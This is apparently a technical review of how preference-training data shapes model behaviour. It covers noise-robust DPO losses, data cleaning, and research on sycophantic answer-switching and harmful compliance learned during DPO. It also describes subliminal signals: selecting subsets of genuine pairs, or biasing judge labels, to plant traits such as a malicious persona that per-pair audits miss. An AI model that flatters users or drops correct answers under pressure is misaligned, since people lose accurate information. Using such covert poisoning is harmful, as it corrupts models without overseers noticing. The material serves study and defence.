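The factor of 1 − 2ε fits Fu and Xue's first-round win rates well. With clean labels, the policy led the SFT model by 8.2 points. The factor predicts leads of 6.6 points with 10% of labels reversed, 3.3 with 30% and zero with 50%, and the measured leads were 6.8, 3.0 and 0.6. Those reversals were random, and the factor doesn't cover a judge's consistent biases, which the policy can learn as if they were correct.

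Deng and colleagues describe a related effect, in which noise shrinks the gap a model learns between two responses. Suppose one response is better by 2 points, so judges should prefer it 88% of the time. If the judge's error is equally likely to raise or lower that gap by 2 points, the preference rate is 98% half the time and 50% the other half. The average is 74%, which corresponds to a gap of only 1.05 points. Keeping pairs with large gaps counteracts this, since errors are less likely to reverse them, but it also favours pairs whose errors exaggerated the gap, so it can overcorrect.

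### Losses that allow for noise

Two early proposals kept every pair and changed the loss instead. Write ℓ(m) = −log σ(m) for the ordinary DPO loss. Conservative DPO, which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, assumes that each label is wrong with probability ε:

(1 − ε) ℓ(m) + ε ℓ(−m).

This loss is lowest at a finite margin, 2.2 for ε = 0.1, and pushes the margin back down if it goes higher. It therefore also limits the unbounded margins to which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues objected. Robust DPO, which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced in 2024, subtracts the second term:

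[(1 − ε) ℓ(m) − ε ℓ(−m)] / (1 − 2ε).

Averaged over random label flips at rate ε, the robust loss equals the ordinary loss on clean labels. Fu and Xue say it is guaranteed to be consistent under such noise. At ε = 0.1, the conservative weight is 0.4 at a margin of zero and falls to zero at 2.2, above which the conservative loss pushes margins back down. The robust weight starts at 0.63 and never drops below 0.125, so the robust loss keeps pushing margins up however large they get.

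Both losses need an estimate of ε and apply the same rate to every pair, although a near-tie is much more likely to have a wrong label than a pair with one correct and one nonsensical answer. Pang and colleagues point out that these losses tolerate noise without measuring the effect of individual pairs.

### Removing or relabelling

A cleaning method can remove the pairs it flags as doubtful or reverse their labels. In the earlier example, 90% of the pool's labels are correct and the reward model ranks 80% of pairs correctly. Removing the pairs where the reward model disagrees with the label raises label accuracy to 97%. Reversing those labels instead corrects 8 in every 100 pairs but makes 18 wrong, so accuracy falls to 80%, the same as the reward model's. Relabelling with a reward model makes sense only when the model is more accurate than the existing labels, whereas removal can help even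 when it is less accurate.

Label accuracy is only a proxy for the trained model's performance, since removing pairs also shrinks the pool and can change its mix of topics. In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) built the benchmark PrefCleanBench to measure that performance directly. It compares 13 cleaning methods under one protocol, across several datasets, model architectures and preference-training algorithms. They argue that the field previously had no systematic evaluation of how well automated cleaning works or how far its benefits carry over to other settings.

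## Behaviours that no single pair shows

Most selection and cleaning rules score pairs one at a time, which works only if a pool's faults lie in particular pairs. A model can also learn a trait from a slight difference between chosen and rejected responses that recurs across tens of thousands of pairs, none of which looks wrong by itself. The best-documented case is sycophantic agreement, in which a model drops a correct answer because the user objects.

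### Backing down when a user objects

Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced this behaviour through the released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B Instruct. In their test, the model answers a multiple-choice question from MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge. The user then objects in one of 11 ways, such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Acknowledge the mistake." All 49 models in the study had answered the 1,000 questions correctly, so any changed answer is wrong. The sycophancy rate is the share of questions on which the model changes its answer, averaged over the 11 objections.

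The rate was 12.5% after SFT, 31.6% after DPO and 33.0% after reinforcement learning. The rise during DPO varied widely between objections. One objection never changed an answer after either SFT or DPO, while another's success rate rose from 10.3% to 59.5%.

About half of the Olmo 3 pool consists of delta-learning pairs, in which the chosen response comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B. Blank and colleagues trained the SFT checkpoint on these pairs and, separately, on the pool's judged pairs. They also tried other labels and losses.

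| Training after SFT | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5 |
| DPO, full pool | 31.6 |
| DPO, judged pairs only | 21.1 |
| DPO, delta-learning pairs only | 38.1 |
| DPO, delta-learning pairs with labels reversed | 0.6 |
| SFT on the full pool's chosen responses | 21.3 |
| Six other contrastive losses, full pool | 32.4 to 44.5 |

(The paper's text gives 35% for the delta-learning pairs, while its full results give 38.1%.) Reversing the labels took the rate far below its starting point, so the direction of the preference matters. But the reversed model was also worse in general. Its MMLU accuracy was 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the model trained on the original labels, partly because it often rambled past the length limit before answering.

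A test on Tülu 3 8B rules out the prompts as the cause. The official DPO stage, which used judged pairs, lowered the sycophancy rate from 11.4% to 7.0%. Blank and colleagues kept its prompts and starting model but replaced the responses with ones from Qwen3 32B and Qwen3 0.6B, and the rate rose to 27.0%. The new pool had different generators and no judge, so the comparison can't separate the effects of those two changes.

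### How a difference between generators becomes a reward

Suppose model C writes every chosen response and model R every rejected one. Someone who sees the two responses to a prompt, y₁ and y₂, in random order can calculate the probability that C wrote y₁. If p_C(y) and p_R(y) are the probabilities that the two models give to a response, the answer is

p_C(y₁) p_R(y₂) / [p_C(y₁) p_R(y₂) + p_C(y₂) p_R(y₁)] = σ( log(p_C(y₁)/p_R(y₁)) − log(p_C(y₂)/p_R(y₂)) ).

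This is the Bradley-Terry formula with log(p_C(y)/p_R(y)) as the reward. DPO fits its implicit reward to the labels, so it pushes the policy towards this log-ratio, which has no term for quality. A response gets a high reward if C is much more likely than R to write it, for whatever reason.

Blank and colleagues apply the same reasoning to sycophancy. In their test, Qwen3 32B switches its answer 13.6% of the time and Qwen3 0.6B 0.6% of the time, a log-ratio of about 3.1. At β = 1, a policy that fully learned this difference would multiply its odds of switching by about 26. The SFT model's rate would rise from 12.5% to 79%, or fall to 0.5% with the labels reversed. The measured rates were 38.1%, and 0.6% with the labels reversed. The calculation can't be expected to predict the exact size of the change, because the real runs used a length-normalised loss and stopped long before its minimum.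 But it explains how the trained model could end up almost three times as sycophantic as Qwen3 32B, which wrote its chosen responses, much as training on pairs with three headings in the chosen response and two in the rejected one produced answers with 81 headings.

The formula covers only responses to the pool's own prompts, and almost none of those prompts contain a user objecting to an answer. The prediction therefore assumes that the policy learns a general difference between the two generators and applies it to conversations where a user does object.

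To test the prediction, Blank and colleagues trained 15 more models, each on responses from a different pair of generators from the same family. The log-ratio of the generators' sycophancy rates predicted the trained model's rate with an R² of 0.76, meaning that it accounted for about three-quarters of the variation. Some of the pools used the same two generators with their roles swapped:

| Chosen generator (rate) | Rejected generator (rate) | Trained model's rate |
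|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (44.9) | Llama 3.2 1B (24.2) | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B (24.2) | Llama 3.1 8B (44.9) | 5.1 |
| OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | 17.9 |
| OLMo 2 32B (27.1) | OLMo 2 7B (46.4) | 11.9 |
| Qwen3 4B (6.7) | Qwen3 14B (5.3) | 6.6 |
| Qwen3 14B (5.3) | Qwen3 4B (6.7) | 24.5 |

The OLMo 2 rows are good evidence for the theory, because the smaller model is more sycophantic and the trained model's rate followed sycophancy, not size. In the Qwen rows, the rate followed size instead. Choosing the 14B model, which is slightly less sycophantic than the 4B model, nearly doubled the starting rate, and choosing the 4B model halved it. Something else about larger models may therefore also transfer.

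The overall fit also depends heavily on Qwen3 0.6B, which was one of the generators in every pool with an extreme log-ratio. Across the ten pools without it, the published rates give an R² of only about 0.2. The theory predicts well when two generators behave very differently and poorly when they behave similarly.

If the cause is a difference between the two responses, training on the chosen responses alone should have a weaker effect. SFT on them produced less than half of DPO's increase, while all six other contrastive losses produced an increase at least as large as DPO's. The highest figure, 44.5%, is unreliable because the model that produced it gave no readable answer to nearly half the objections. But ORPO, which trains without a reference model, reached 44.1% with almost no unreadable answers.

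### How far the result depends on the test

The 11 objections give no alternative answer. Blank and colleagues also tried six that name a specific wrong option, but the Olmo 3 SFT model already gave in to those 97.5% of the time, so DPO had little room to increase that rate.

Other measures of sycophancy show a similar pattern. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three published tests on the checkpoints of Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3. SycEval rebuts a model's correct answers to mathematical and medical questions with increasingly forceful arguments. The Perez test checks whether a model sides with the user's stated opinions, and ELEPHANT checks whether it flatters people who ask for advice. The first two rows of the table are from Blank and colleagues.

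| Test | Olmo 3, SFT | Olmo 3, DPO | Tülu 3, SFT | Tülu 3, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objection without an alternative | 12.5 | 31.6 | 11.4 | 7.0 |
| Objection naming a wrong option | 97.5 | 96.7 | 71.4 | 61.2 |
| SycEval | 60.5 | 63.8 | 50.9 | 45.1 |
| Perez | 79.6 | 81.8 | 84.8 | 92.0 |
| ELEPHANT | 83.9 | 87.9 | 74.5 | 73.7 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that preference training is probably not the main cause of sycophancy, since the SFT checkpoints already had at least 92% of the later score in every comparison. That seems right for most kinds of sycophancy. The large effect of DPO on Olmo 3 appears only when the user objects without suggesting another answer, so the two papers don't contradict each other.

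The behaviour that transferred may be narrower than the word "sycophancy" implies. When Blank and colleagues told the SFT model to be extremely sycophantic and always agree, its switching rate rose by only 0.8 points, but telling it to yield to social pressure raised the rate by 16 points. The Qwen responses also made Tülu 3 more likely to give in to a vague objection but less likely to accept a wrong option that the user named (the rate fell from 71.4% to 59.7%), whereas a general tendency to please users would have raised both rates.

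Researchers at Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models and their data, expected DPO on the Olmo 3 pool to increase sycophancy overall. In *Predictive Data Debugging* (2026), they report that the overall effect was roughly neutral, but that the trained models praised users who asked nonsensical questions about physics.

Blank and colleagues trained only Olmo and Tülu models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for larger models or other training pipelines.

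### Searching the pairs for a cause

The Olmo 3 pool appears to have no pairs in which only the chosen reply gives in, which would have been a simple explanation for the behaviour. Only 4% of its pairs have more than one turn. A keyword search followed by a model's review found just 11 in which a user corrects a fact, and in those both replies accept the correction and differ only in quality.

The preference labels, if anything, favour agreement only when the user is right, which is evidence against the alternative explanation that the policy learned to agree with users in general. Blank and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 rate how far each response in every pair endorsed the user's stated view. Agreement was slightly less common in chosen responses (5.9%) than in rejected ones (6.4%). When only one response in a pair endorsed a false belief, that response was chosen 10.6% of the time, compared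 with 87.3% when the belief was true.

Pools with human labels reward agreement, but only weakly. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) graded responses from three human-labelled datasets. In Anthropic's helpful-harmless data, the preferred response was the more agreeable one in 35.5% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 24.9%. The same gap was 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. Much, but not all, of these gaps came from cases where the user was right. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, Arena voters favoured the more agreeable response by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

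Blank and colleagues next tried to find the responsible pairs from the model's internal activity. They measured how this activity differed between the DPO and SFT models' answers in the sycophancy test, and how it differed between the chosen and rejected responses in each training pair. They suspected the pairs whose difference pointed in the same direction as the difference between the models' answers. Removing up to 60,000 of these pairs and retraining did not reduce sycophancy.

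Training on random subsets of the delta-learning pairs helps explain why filtering did not work. The rate was 14.3% with 10,000 pairs, 17.9% with 20,000, 27.3% with 50,000 and 31.1% with 75,000, which is almost the same as with the full pool. Larger subsets also meant more training steps, which may account for part of the rise. Even if all 60,000 suspect pairs had been delta-learning pairs, about 65,000 delta-learning pairs would have remained, enough for most of the effect. Filtering could have worked only if the suspect pairs had far more influence than the average pair, and apparently they did not.

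### Behaviours that filtering can remove

The same method had worked on another behaviour. In Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026), Xiao and Aranguri studied OLMo 2 7B, which became more willing during DPO to comply with a harmful request if the user added a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. They ranked the 378,000 pairs in its pool and retrained the model after three different changes:

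- Removing the 30,000 most suspicious pairs cut harmful responses by 63%, with no loss in mathematics or instruction-following.
- Swapping the labels of those pairs cut harmful responses by 78%, at a small cost in mathematics.
- Removing all responses from the four worst of the 20 generators cut harmful responses by 84%.

The cause is visible in the ranked pairs. In the top-ranked ones, the chosen response complies with an offensive or explicit request and the rejected one refuses. The lowest-ranked pairs show the reverse, so the pool contained contradictory lessons about refusal. The method takes about 12 hours on one H100 processor and costs a tenth as much as ranking the pairs with a language model or a gradient-based method. *Concept Influence* (2026) likewise found that simple probes of a model's internal activity could compete with an attribution method while running 20 times as fast.

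Refusal may be unusually easy to filter out. Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, trained Olmo 3 7B on 25,000 SFT examples and tried to remove seven behaviours by filtering the data, including bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. For most of them, removing the 10% of examples most closely linked to the behaviour worked no better than removing a random 10%. Refusal was the one clear exception. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", yet the model still said it after 10% of the data was removed. Deleting every bold marker from the training text did not change how often the model used bold.

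Rosser and Lee suspect that the model acquired many of these habits before SFT, as parts of a general assistant character, and that almost any assistant-style training brings them out. Training only on coding problems produced most of the same behaviours, which supports their view. They studied SFT with a small set of added parameters, so the result doesn't transfer directly to DPO. The explanation would fit sycophancy in Olmo 3, though, because the SFT model already gave in almost every time a user named a wrong option. DPO may have extended that habit to vaguer objections.

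### How weak signals add up

Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, show that an ordinary preference pool can hold signals for traits never mentioned in its text. They selected subsets of existing pools, without writing or altering any response. Models trained on these subsets came to prefer a particular animal, reply in a language absent from the data, or take on a malicious persona, depending on the subset. The same subset had similar effects on models from different families.

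Their explanation starts from a regularity in language models. An instruction such as "always reply in Spanish" makes some responses more likely and others less likely, even when the prompt is unrelated and in English. To a good approximation, each instruction acts as a direction in a space with about 10,000 dimensions, and each response has a position in that space. The instruction's effect on the response's log-probability depends on how well the two line up. They call this log-linearity. A preference pair also has a direction, from its rejected response to its chosen one, which usually points very slightly towards or away from any given trait.

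In an ordinary pool, these slight alignments largely cancel. Suppose each of 10,000 pairs pushes the policy one unit towards or away from a trait at random. The typical net push is about 100 units. If every pair also leans towards the trait by a tenth of a unit, those leans add up to 1,000 units, although the lean in any one pair is far too small to notice. Syla and Li (2026), in lecture notes on the work, point out that the argument also assumes that training mainly shifts the model's default behaviour and leaves the positions of responses roughly where they were. Because this is a simplification, the theory is better at predicting the direction of a change than its size.

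A person could change what a pool teaches just by choosing which pairs to leave out. Every remaining pair would be genuine, so an auditor who read them one by one would find nothing wrong.

Delta learning could accidentally introduce a consistent bias, since the same two generators write every pair. Blank and colleagues applied the selection method to Olmo 3's delta-learning pairs. Under Olmo 3's own training settings, the 25,000 pairs ranked most sycophantic had no more effect than 25,000 random pairs, and more aggressive settings gave a difference of less than three points. The method worked on an older Tülu pool made without delta learning. Blank and colleagues infer that the signal in the delta-learning pairs is spread too evenly for selection to concentrate it.

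The transfer between model families is surprising given earlier work. In 2025, Anthropic reported that a model trained on number sequences from a teacher that preferred owls came to prefer them too, an effect called subliminal learning. The effect did not occur reliably when the teacher and student had different base models, which suggested that the signal was specific to one model. The signals in preference pools seem more general, perhaps because the prompts and responses are much more varied than lists of numbers.

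### Signals in the labels alone

A biased judge can pass on a trait even when it writes none of the text. In *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues, 2026), a copy of Qwen 2.5 7B with no special instructions wrote several number sequences for each prompt. A second copy, instructed to love a certain animal, picked one sequence to label as chosen and another to label as rejected.

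DPO on these pairs raised the first model's preference for lions by 9.5 points and for cats by 5.5 points, relative to a control. Reversing the labels lowered the preference for cats by 7.9 points, so the effect followed the direction of the labels. The effect was weak for pandas. A second round of training strengthened the effect in some cases.

The experiment shows that such transfer is possible under favourable conditions. The judge and the trained model were copies of the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the judge's choices came from its exact probabilities instead of a written verdict. Still, a pool may carry hidden signals even when its responses come from a neutral source. Varying the generators, which Blank and colleagues recommend to counter sycophancy, would not remove a bias in the judge.

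### Reading the pool as a whole

An audit has to examine the whole pool if the cause is spread across it. In *Anatomy of Post-Training*, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026) predicted what DPO would change before running it. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable concepts, and measured how much more often each group of related concepts appeared in the chosen responses than in the rejected ones. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B on the Olmo 3 pool and compared its answers before and after training. The predicted changes matched the actual ones with an R² of 0.9. Predictions for particular kinds of prompt were less accurate, with an R² of 0.58, partly because many of these kinds made up only about 0.1% of the pool.

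The method found groups of pairs that reward compliance with unsafe requests, and the trained model did become less safe. However, Bhalla and colleagues tested the method's predictions on prompts from the pool, so it is unclear how well it would predict a change that appears only elsewhere, such as backing down in the second turn of a conversation.

Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, try to put a hidden trait into words. Without changing the model's parameters, their method, SALVE, searches for the system prompt that best fits the training data. A prompt that describes the trait should fit better than one that doesn't. On number sequences from teachers told to love an animal, 18 of the 20 prompts it recovered named the right animal. It could also recover the trait from data that failed to change a student's behaviour, so a dataset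 may carry a hidden trait even if a model trained on it seems unaffected.

They then tested SALVE on 25,000-pair subsets that they selected from an older Tülu pool to make models sycophantic or malicious. A language model read each recovered prompt and guessed how training might have changed the trained model's behaviour. For almost all of the five models they tried, at least one of three runs produced a prompt from which the language model could often guess the trait. Prompts recovered from random subsets almost never suggested either trait.

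The recovered prompts also contain invented details. One that correctly described flattery also mentioned being judgmental about carbs. A single prompt can capture only a pool's strongest effects, and Hu and colleagues tested only data constructed or selected to carry a trait. They have not tried the method on a pool like Olmo 3's, where the sycophancy was unintended.
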